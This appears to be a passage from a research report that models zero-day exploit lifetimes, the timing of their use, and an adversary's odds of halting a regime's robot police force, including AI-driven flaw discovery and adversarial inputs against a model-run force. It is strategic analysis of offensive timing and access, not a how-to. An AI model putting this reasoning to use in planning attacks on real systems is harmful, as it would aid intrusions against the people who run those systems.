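In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long attackers use a flaw before anyone discloses it. They took publicly known flaws in Windows software, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched years of download records for each file's first appearance. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before disclosure, and 11 of those had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months, and seven lasted more than a year. The dates listed for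 the 18 attacks give an average of about 360 days, so the published mean may be slightly low.

These figures are old, because the attacks took place between 2008 and 2011. The records begin in February 2008, and two of the attacks first appear in that month, so those two may have started earlier. The method missed 24 zero-days that analysts at the security company Symantec had reported in the same years, and it can't include attacks that nobody discovered.

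Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the data. Attacks using the other three reached between 20,000 and 1.5 million computers before the flaws were disclosed, and lasted 261, 319 and 885 days. An attack that reaches many machines may still go unnoticed if they all keep working.

Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's investigations in 2025, intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get inside by being hired under false identities. Some intruders who used a back door called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

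The 312-day and 14-day figures measure different things, so they don't show that the life of a used flaw has fallen. Bilge and Dumitras followed each flaw across all its victims until disclosure, whereas Mandiant times single intrusions, only 32% of which began with an exploit. Detecting an intruder also doesn't always reveal the flaw. Kutscher notes that organisations often keep their logs for 90 days, so the victim of a 400-day intrusion may have no record of how it began. The attacker could then use the same flaw again, there or elsewhere.

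The older data suggest that a flaw used quietly has a 30 to 40% chance of lasting another year. The upper figure is the share of attacks that lasted a year, seven out of 18. The lower figure assumes a constant rate of discovery and a mean time to discovery of 312 days. The true chance is probably higher, because the attacks that stayed secret longest are the most likely to be missing from the data.

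### A mass shutdown announces itself

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, attribute the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to Iran and report that it spread to 30,000 workstations. The company noticed the attack promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. The attack didn't reach the company's critical infrastructure, which was on isolated networks.

Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, point out that after a visible attack the owner still has to find the flaw before anyone can write a patch. The repair could then take nine weeks to seven months on the earlier estimates. The flaw would therefore remain after it stopped being secret, but the regime could shut the adversary out long before the repair by disconnecting the robots or switching them off.

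Switching the robots off would defeat a plotter, but it would suit people who only wanted them gone, at least until the regime brought them back. If the regime can restore 1,000 of its 10,000 patrol robots a day, half the force returns after five days. But robots restored without a fix can fail again in the same way if the adversary can still reach them. The regime would have to choose between restoring robots that might fail again and going without them for weeks.

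When an attack is open, every other adversary also learns that a flaw exists and roughly what it does. AI agents have found an exploit from about that much information. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Schneier, thinks open-source projects therefore need new procedures for handling flaws. A protest movement that halted the robots might show a hostile state where to look for the flaw.

### Whether to use it now or wait

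Someone who holds an exploit risks losing it either by using it or by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice. In each period, such as a year, the holder knows the current stake $s$, which is how much an attack would gain now, but knows only how likely each future stake is. Persistence, $P$, is the chance that the exploit survives a period unused, and stealth, $S$, is the chance that it survives a period in which the holder uses it. The factor $w$ discounts the future, so with $w = 0.9$ a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.

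The holder sets a threshold $T$ and attacks whenever the stake is at least that high. The value of the exploit is then

$$V = \Pr(s \ge T)\bigl(E[s \mid s \ge T] + wSV\bigr) + \bigl(1 - \Pr(s \ge T)\bigr)\,wPV.$$

An attack yields the average of the stakes at or above the threshold, plus the discounted value of the exploit if it survives. Waiting yields nothing now, but the exploit is more likely to survive.

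Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by calculating $V$ for each possible one, but a simpler rule follows from their equation. Attacking now is worth $s + wSV$ and waiting is worth $wPV$, so an attack pays when

$$s \ge w(P - S)V.$$

The right-hand side is what the attack costs in lost future opportunities.

In their basic example, the stake each year is the roll of a fair die. Take $w = 0.9$ and a stealth of 0.2, which suits open use because it is close to the earlier assumption that an owner leaves a quarter of known flaws open. A persistence of 0.87 matches RAND's average yearly rate of loss. With a threshold of 3, the holder attacks in four years out of six, for an average stake of 4.5. Solving the equation gives

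$$V = \frac{\tfrac{4}{6} \times 4.5}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.87 + \tfrac{4}{6} \times 0.9 \times (0.87 - 0.2)} \approx 4.85.$$

The cost of attacking is then $0.9 \times 0.67 \times 4.85$, or about 2.9, so using the exploit pays from a stake of 3.

If persistence falls to 0.5, the value falls to about 4.30 and the future value lost by attacking falls to about 1.2, so attacking is worthwhile when the stake is 2 or more. Persistence can realistically be that low when an attack needs several flaws at once. Stuxnet used four zero-days, and if each had an independent 87% chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting that long would have been 57%.

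The most important political events matter far more than ordinary ones, so Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes that double with each face of the die, from 1 to 32. The same rule is used for both kinds of stakes in the table.

| Persistence | Stealth | Ordinary die: attack from | Doubling stakes: attack from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.2 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

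In both columns, a shorter lifetime favours using the exploit earlier, and the change is larger when the stakes are uneven. A holder who would have waited for a 5 or a 6 on the die should now attack on a 3. High stealth also favours early use, because an attack needs little justification if the holder will probably still be able to use the exploit afterwards.

The direction of the effect is more dependable than the exact thresholds, which shift with the assumed persistence. With a persistence of 0.89, which fits a flaw that has already lasted a year, what the holder loses by attacking in the ordinary game rises to just over 3, so the holder should wait for a 4.

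### What the model leaves out

Hall and Rowe, drawing on the political scientist Max Smeets, distinguish single-use weapons, which stop working because their use leads to a patch, from perishable ones, which lose their effect even if nobody uses them. In the model, a single-use exploit has a stealth near zero and a perishable one has a persistence below one. The same exploit can be both.

Smeets's work also shows that giving an exploit a single value of $S$ is a simplification. A weapon that stops a whole system is likely to reveal itself sooner than one used for spying, so the same exploit can have two very different values. A holder might spy with it every year but use it to halt the force only in a crisis. If an exploit in quiet use has a 30 to 40% chance of lasting the year, compared with 87% for one left alone, a holder who spies with it is likely to lose the chance of a shutdown before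 the crisis comes.

The model also assumes that each year's stake is independent of the last. This fits an uprising poorly, because an uprising may grow over several weeks. Someone who watches protests spread has a reason to wait even when the current stake is above the threshold, because the stake will probably soon be higher. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that this kind of dependence would matter over short intervals, but they don't model it.

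Their case studies illustrate the model without really testing it. They attribute Iran's haste in attacking Aramco to high stakes, because Iran wanted to show that it wasn't passive after Stuxnet. For Chinese espionage, where the stakes weren't especially high, they suggest that China expected its exploits to expire soon or to go unnoticed by some targets. Both explanations are plausible, but if they can infer persistence, stealth and stakes from what an attacker did, the model can account for almost any timing.

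The Chinese case shows that stealth depends on the target as well as the attacker. Victims often discovered the spying, but it continued, partly because many of them hadn't patched known flaws. If a regime leaves a flaw open after an attack, the exploit in effect has more stealth than its maker designed into it.

### Whether AI makes holders attack sooner

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for flaws would make unused exploits less likely to keep working and lead holders to use them sooner. A 2026 forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's Mythos model. Holders who expect AI searches to find their stored flaws soon have a reason to use them while they still work. The author says they have no substantial background in cybersecurity and lists several doubts.

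One doubt is that Mythos may not find the same flaws as the most skilled people do, in which case persistence in the model would hardly change. The Windows test described earlier supports this doubt somewhat, because the AI models found only a quarter of the flaws that Microsoft later fixed. Another doubt is that a rare, very valuable use may still be worth waiting for. With doubling stakes it can be, but the threshold falls from 16 to 4 when persistence drops from 0.87 to 0.5.

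The author also suggests that holders who expect to get AI tools of their own may feel less urgency, because they will be able to replace what they lose. In the model, however, easy replacement lowers the threshold for using a flaw, because someone who can soon find another gives up little by using this one. A final doubt is that holders may have seen the change coming and acted before the public announcement.

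People who sell security products or exploits are more confident. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, an offensive-security firm, calls an exploit a "half-day" if nobody has disclosed the flaw but AI models are searching the software heavily. She writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that buyers have to assume a shorter life for such an exploit and weigh the risks of using it earlier. Her firm has an interest in this market, but the distinction is useful. An exploit for a flaw in a robot's open-source components would be a half-day, while one for a flaw in control software that only the regime holds might not be.

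*Project Glasswing*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, goes further and predicts that states' stockpiles of exploits are "about to be useless". The evidence doesn't support that yet. In the Windows test, nearly three-quarters of the models' finds still caused a crash nine months later. Forrester expects states to use their exploits now to steal data or gain footholds for later. A foothold could survive a patch, as Velvet Ant's did, but it is probably a less reliable way to keep access for a crisis than an unused exploit. If defenders found espionage intrusions at a constant rate, with the median of 122 days that Mandiant reports, only about 13% would last a year. Mandiant's figure leaves out intrusions that nobody found, so the real share is higher, but it would have to be several times higher to match an unused exploit's chance of lasting that long.

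It is harder to show that holders have begun to use the exploits they have stockpiled. In *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (2026), Geenens, who works for the security company Radware, argues that holding an exploit has become riskier. Geenens cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that put the average attack at eight hours before disclosure in July 2026, compared with 21.5 days after disclosure in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports from the same project that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before disclosure rose from 31% to 73.2% in five years.

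Those figures exaggerate any recent speed-up because the Clock counts only flaws with a known attack. July's figures include a flaw disclosed in June if attackers used it before disclosure, but not if they first use it in December. Attacks on the latest year's flaws therefore always look faster than they will once later attacks are counted. The NIST-led *SoK* figures given earlier largely avoid this problem, and they show no trend.

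Google's count of exploited zero-days did rise, but that could mean either that holders were using old exploits or that attackers were finding new ones. At least one was new: in May 2026 Google researchers described what they believe is the first zero-day exploit built with AI, according to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*. Criminals had planned to use it in a "mass exploitation event", but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about trust in a login check, a kind of mistake that language models are good at spotting. When AI makes a flaw easy to find, an attacker saving it for one large attack can easily lose the use of it first.

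A government may also give up stored flaws by reporting them to the maker. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI is finding so many. If those changes led it to report more flaws, anyone else holding the same ones would lose them too.

### One decisive moment or many small ones

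An adversary who is waiting for one decisive moment needs persistence. Suppose a revolt has a 5% chance of starting in any year, and the adversary will use the exploit only then. With a yearly chance $p$ of a revolt, the chance that one comes while the exploit still works is

$$\frac{p}{1 - (1 - p)P}.$$

With a persistence of 0.87 this is about 29%, and with 0.5 it is less than 10%. Stealth doesn't change either figure, because the adversary only needs the exploit to work once.

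How long repeated harassment can last depends on the exploit's stealth, $S$. An exploit used in every period until it fails lasts $1/(1 - S)$ periods on average, which is 1.25 with a stealth of 0.2 and five with a stealth of 0.8. Axelrod and Iliev find that when stakes are constant, it is best to use the exploit at once and for as long as possible. Criminals are often in this position, because a stolen credit card is worth about the same this year as next.

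Attackers whose exploits are easily noticed can keep operating if they have replacements. The spyware company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and moved from one to the next as makers patched them, according to Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. A protest movement that used its only exploit to visibly shut down automated security forces would probably have nothing left for the next crackdown.

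Coup plotters can choose when to act, so they need an exploit to last only a few months. A movement that wants to stop a crackdown may have to keep one for years before the crackdown comes. If AI searches for flaws shorten the time an exploit stays usable, they will therefore hinder movements trying to check a ruler more than plotters planning a coup.

The regime can learn little about its safety from years without an attack. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving an exploit for a crisis.

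## A worked estimate of the window

An adversary who keeps finding flaws can lose one and still have others, so they don't have to keep a single exploit working while they wait for a crisis. The last step of the estimate therefore depends on whether the adversary has at least one usable flaw on the day it is needed and can reach the machines with it, not on how long a single flaw lasts.

Every input below is illustrative. Some are based on the measurements in earlier sections, and the rest are judgements.

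### Counting the stock

Suppose an adversary finds $\lambda$ usable flaws a year, and each stays usable for $W$ years on average. ($W$ now stands for a mean life, not the length of the window.) In a steady state, the average number in hand is

$$L = \lambda W.$$

This is Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) dates it to Little's 1961 proof. If two customers a minute enter a shop and stay ten minutes on average, there are 20 in the shop on average, however much individual visits vary in length.

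If the finds arrive at random, the chance of holding at least one flaw is $1 - e^{-\lambda W}$. With a chance $q$ of reaching enough machines, the chance that the window is open on a given day is

$$P = q\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda W}\bigr).$$

The table uses two finds a year and a 30% chance of access.

| Mean usable life | Average stock | Chance of holding a flaw | Chance of also reaching the machines |
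|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 13.8 | Almost 100% | 30% |
| 1 year | 2 | 86% | 26% |
| 0.1 years | 0.2 | 18% | 5% |

Cutting the mean life from 6.9 years to one year reduces the final figure by only four percentage points, because an attacker needs only one flaw and having two is nearly as good as having fourteen.

The formula applies $q$ once because all the flaws depend on the same access. If the adversary can't get into the network, having more exploits doesn't help. Giving each flaw a separate 30% chance would raise the result in the top row from 30% to 98%.

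The number of flaws an adversary holds can take years to reach a steady state. With a mean life of 6.9 years and a constant hazard, an adversary who started searching a year ago would hold about 1.9 flaws on average, compared with 13.8 at steady state. The chance of holding at least one would already be 84%.

The formula also gives the chance of having a usable flaw on a single day. If a revolt lasts $t$ years and a flaw would be useful at any time during it, $W + t$ replaces $W$. For flaws that last 0.1 years, a month-long revolt raises the chance of having one from 18% to 31%. An attack that needs two flaws at once is less likely to be ready. With an average stock of two flaws, the chance of holding at least two is 59%, compared with 86% for at least one.

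### Finds and lifetimes

RAND's data on BUSBY give a rough guide to $\lambda$. They average about 0.2 exploits a year per vendor, or about 2.5 a year each for Microsoft, Linux and Apple, assuming an even split among those three. Two a year is therefore plausible for a specialist group working on a major platform.

Using counts of bugs found by AI would make $\lambda$ far too high, because it should include only working exploits. Pesoli and colleagues describe an early search of Firefox by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Several hundred attempts to build exploits then produced two crude ones, which worked only in a test environment with security features removed. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that newer models do much better, but turning a bug report into an exploit that works on a robot still takes much more work.

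The Windows test provides newer evidence on lifetimes than RAND's. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, 110 of the models' 248 findings (44%) still caused a crash nine months later. The figure of nearly three-quarters given earlier was much higher because it divided survivors from all the experiments by the total from the main comparison alone. At a constant hazard, 44% implies a mean life of about 11 months. The typical flaw may last somewhat longer, because these findings count a flaw once for each model that found it.

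The average combines two kinds of flaw with very different lifetimes. Only ten of the 64 findings that could have let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges survived the nine months, compared with 50 of the 70 that could only cause a crash. These shares imply mean lives of about five months and 2.2 years. Microsoft presumably repairs the most dangerous flaws first. If a regime did the same, people who only wanted to stop the robots would have longer-lasting flaws to use than plotters who wanted to command them.

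### Three forces

The adversary in these estimates is a foreign state that has had years to prepare and needs to halt more than half of the robots.

For a connected, centrally patched force, the middle estimate of $\lambda$ is two a year. The low estimate is BUSBY's average per vendor, and the high one assumes that AI tools multiply the middle value by five. The middle estimate of a flaw's life is 1.2 years. It combines about a year of secrecy, which is close to the Windows result and to Logan Brown's estimate, with nine to ten weeks for repair. The low estimate of life reflects how quickly Microsoft removed severe flaws, and the high one adds the same repair time to the 3.4-year mean for software that programmers constantly rewrite. Nobody has measured $q$. An attacker who controlled the update server could reach every robot, but only testers and researchers are known to have taken control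 of machines like these, so its range is 5% to 70%.

An isolated, slowly patched force is harder to study because an outsider first has to capture a robot, so the middle value for finds is one every two years. Flaws also last longer in such a force. RAND's exponential model gives a mean lifetime of 5.3 years if robots retire after ten years, and adding half a year for repair brings this to 5.8. The low value for lifetime adds the same repair time to Brown's one year, and the high value assumes that nobody maintains the software. The low and high values of $q$ come from the earlier example of 50 depots. The low value is about one in a thousand, which applies if the adversary has to enter most of the depots separately, and the high value is 30%, which applies if the depots share update drives.

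The stock formula fits poorly for a force directed by a single trained model, because the adversary keeps reworking an attack on the same weakness instead of collecting separate flaws. The earlier formula for the share of time with a working attack, $1 - d/T$, fits better, where $d$ is the rework time and $T$ is the time between major replacements. The calculation assumes that the adversary can obtain each new model and has already found a weakness like KataGo's, although nobody has demonstrated one that would halt a police force. Here $q$ is the chance of getting the harmful input in front of more than half the robots' sensors. Its middle value is only 10%, because a pattern that confuses one camera affects only the robots that see it.

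The last two columns give the result when one input takes its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values. "Low" means less favourable to the adversary.

| Force and input | Low | Middle | High | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connected: middle result 27%** | | | | | |
| Finds a year | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 6% | 30% |
| Usable life, years | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 19% | 30% |
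| Access | 5% | 30% | 70% | 5% | 64% |
| **Isolated: middle result 5%** | | | | | |
| Finds a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 5% |
| Usable life, years | 1.5 | 5.8 | 10 | 3% | 5% |
| Access | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | 0.1% | 28% |
| **One trained model: middle result 8%** | | | | | |
| Rework time, months | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8% | 9% |
| Months between models | 6 | 12 | 24 | 7% | 9% |
| Access | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 42% |

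The middle results shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the connected force's result ranges from about 0.5% to 70% when the inputs are all set to their low values or all to their high values.

A robot that runs a trained model also runs ordinary software, so the adversary may have a flaw in each. If both flaws depend on the same access, having the second adds little. If the cameras offer a separate way in, with an independent chance of working, the connected force's 27% rises to about 33%.

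### Why access matters most

Access moves the result most in all three forces. For the isolated force and the one with a trained model, this is partly because access has the widest range of the three inputs. But the formula also gives it more weight. A 10% increase in $q$ always raises $P$ by 10%. The same increase in finds or lifetimes raises it by roughly 10% multiplied by

$$\frac{L e^{-L}}{1 - e^{-L}},$$

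which is less than one for any stock. At the connected force's average stock of 2.4 flaws, the increase is about 2.4%. At RAND's 13.8, it is almost nothing.

When a group's stock of usable flaws is far below one, as it would be for most citizens' groups, how often it finds flaws and how long they last matter nearly as much as access. A group that finds a usable flaw in the connected force once in ten years, with the same 1.2-year life, has an 11% chance of holding one on a given day. If its chance of access is 5%, its chance of having both is about 0.6%. Finding flaws twice as often would nearly double that.

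The share of the force that the adversary needs can matter more than anything in the table. If the adversary has to enter each depot separately, as in the earlier example, a state that needs more than half of the isolated robots has about a 0.1% chance of an open window, while plotters with the same flaws who need only a quarter have about a 74% chance.

### When AI speeds up both sides

If AI multiplies the adversary's finds by $k$ and divides the life of each flaw by $k$, the stock doesn't change:

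$$k\lambda \times \frac{W}{k} = \lambda W.$$

With $k = 5$, the adversary facing the connected force finds ten flaws a year instead of two, and each lasts about three months instead of 1.2 years. The adversary still has 2.4 usable flaws on average, but it must use each one sooner, which lowers the stakes at which an attack is worthwhile.

The two effects may not cancel, because a flaw stays usable until it is repaired. Suppose AI cuts the year of secrecy to 0.2 years but repair still takes another 0.2. Each flaw then lasts 0.4 years, and the stock rises from 2.4 to four. The stock falls only if defenders speed up finding and repairing flaws by more than the adversary speeds up finding them, or if the supply of flaws runs down. For example, if the adversary finds twice as many flaws but each lasts only a tenth as long, the stock drops from 2.4 to about 0.5.

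How much lifetimes shrink may also depend on who found the flaw. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, compared repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with a list of bugs that humans had found. Across 28 types of bug, the runs agreed with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as they agreed with the human list. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a listed bug if all nine runs had found it, but a 5% chance if none had. A regime's AI is therefore likely to remove the flaws that an adversary's AI finds, but may leave many of those found by skilled people. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites other evidence that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those that bounty hunters report.

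Speeding up both sides equally can leave the owner worse off. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract more attackers the longer they stay open. In its example, the number of attackers on a flaw grows at a rate of 0.15, slower than the owner's rates of discovery (0.25) and repair (0.20). Attackers exploit a flaw 34 times on average before the owner repairs it. Doubling the speed of both sides raises attacker growth to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50. The expected number of exploits then becomes infinite, because rare flaws that stay undiscovered for a very long time attract enormous numbers of attackers.

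That result depends on doubling only the rate at which attackers arrive. Attacker growth is that rate minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If both rates had doubled, growth would have been 0.30 and the expected number of exploits would have stayed finite. The model also suits many criminals exploiting the same flaw better than it suits a state keeping a flaw secret.

Their broader finding does apply here, that the defence is limited by whichever is slower, discovery or repair. Discovery is slower in the connected force, so halving the time it takes shortens a flaw's usable life by 42%, while halving the repair time shortens it by only 8%.

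### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes the supply with one equation. If $U$ is the number of flaws in the software that nobody has found yet, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - d - \chi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the rate at which new flaws enter, $d$ is the rate at which people or machines discover flaws, and $\chi$ is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as a rewrite or the retirement of a machine. The discovery rate is proportional to $U$, so searches find less as $U$ shrinks.

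If no new flaws are introduced, searching eventually uses up the supply. If new flaws keep being introduced, the supply settles at the level where discoveries and other removals balance the additions. Faster searching then causes a surge of discoveries, but the yearly number eventually falls back to what the rate of new flaws can sustain.

This invented example separates the two sides' searches, which Faghani doesn't do. Suppose 12 new flaws enter the connected force's software each year and none disappear by accident. The regime finds each undiscovered flaw at a rate of one a year, and the adversary at 0.2 a year. Repair takes 0.2 years. These numbers reproduce the middle estimate for the connected force.

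| Long-run case | Unfound flaws | Adversary's finds a year | Usable life, years | Average stock | Chance of holding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 91% |
| Both sides search five times faster | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 55% |
| New flaws also enter five times faster | 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 98% |
| Repair is also five times faster | 10 | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 91% |
| No new flaws enter | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |

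In the second row, the adversary's stock rises to nearly three during the surge of discoveries, then falls to about one after a year. An adversary with new AI tools would therefore do best in the first few months.

The stock stays the same in the long run only if every rate rises together, as in the fourth row. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) similarly assumes that a single AI factor scales the arrival, exploitation and patching of flaws. Whether new flaws will arrive faster depends on how much new code AI writes and how well the regime checks it.

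Reviewing code before it is merged could help a great deal. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewers each caught about three in four newly introduced flaws, and the top three together caught about nine in ten. If a regime kept out nine-tenths of the new flaws in the example, the adversary's average stock would drop from 2.4 to 0.24, and its chance of holding at least one from 91% to 21%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because flaws that get past review may also escape the regime's later searches and last longer. Eight reviewers together still missed 23 flaws, far more than if their errors had been independent.

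The evidence on whether searching depletes the supply of flaws is mixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews a study that found a decline in 15 releases of OpenBSD, but even that study put the median life of a flaw at 2.6 years or more. If a regime froze its software and searched it at that pace, at least 7% of the original flaws would remain after ten years. Another study in the review found that discoveries of flaws in two web servers continued at a roughly steady rate, as they would if the supply were too large for searching to make a difference.

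The Windows test also suggests a large supply of flaws. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol repeatedly with different analysis tools, it found 76 surviving flaws that no model had found in the main comparison. Of these, 58 turned up in only one run, so the model was still far from finding them all.

A surge of discoveries can also exceed what the owner is able to repair. In the third row of the table, 60 new flaws enter each year and the regime eventually finds all of them. If its engineers can repair only 40 a year, the backlog grows by 20 a year and the usable life keeps rising. Faghani adds that an overloaded owner gets worse at deciding which flaws to fix first.

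Faghani's abstract claims that dividing a network into segments can limit an attack's spread more than faster repair does. The simulation results published with it don't support this. In a network built around a few hubs, with discovery eight times faster than normal, the risk score was 0.66 after doubling repair capacity, 0.83 after segmentation and 0.62 after both. The networks are invented and their settings uncalibrated, so these results can't be used to choose between isolation and patching for a real force.

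### Where the estimate can go wrong

The calculation assumes that flaws die one at a time, but a redesign can remove all of them at once. Suppose an adversary finds two flaws a year and loses them only when the regime replaces its software, which happens at random every two years on average. The average stock is four, and the formula gives a 98% chance of holding at least one. The true chance is

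$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + c} = \frac{2}{2 + 0.5} = 80\%,$$

where $c$ is the number of redesigns a year. After each redesign, the adversary has nothing and typically needs about four months to find another flaw. A regime that expects a crisis could replace its software just before it.

How often programmers change the relevant code therefore matters as much as how often someone searches it. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018) measured such changes across 87 versions of Firefox, Linux and the system library glibc. An assessor with access to successive versions of a robot's software could measure its changes in the same way.

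Access can also fail all at once. A 30% chance of access could mean that the adversary can always reach the machines in three out of ten regimes, or that it can reach them on three days out of ten in every regime. Waiting for a better day helps only in the second case, where a long revolt offers a much better chance than a short one. The regime may also cut its network links as soon as a revolt begins, which would make access hardest when the adversary needs it.

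An average lifetime can be misleading when a few flaws last very long. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives a median of 240 days for the attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study, compared with the mean of 312. In a more extreme case, if 90% of flaws last a month and 10% last ten years, the mean is slightly over a year. An adversary who finds two a year will have an 88% chance of holding one after ten years of searching, but only a 30% chance after the first year.

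Uncertainty about the mean life also lowers the result. Suppose there are two finds a year and the mean life is equally likely to be 0.1 years or 1.9. The chance is 18% in the first case and 98% in the second, for an average of 58%. Using the expected mean life of one year would give 86%. An assessor should therefore calculate the result for each plausible lifetime and average the results, not the lifetimes.

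Most of the inputs also come from other kinds of system. BUSBY studied software that anyone could buy, so its rate of finds may be too high for a regime's private code. Windows gets far more scrutiny than such code would, so the lifetimes from Windows may be too short. These errors partly offset each other. If the true rate is a quarter of the assumed rate and the true lifetime is four times as long, the stock is the same. Nothing offsets an error in the chance of access, so it fully affects the result.
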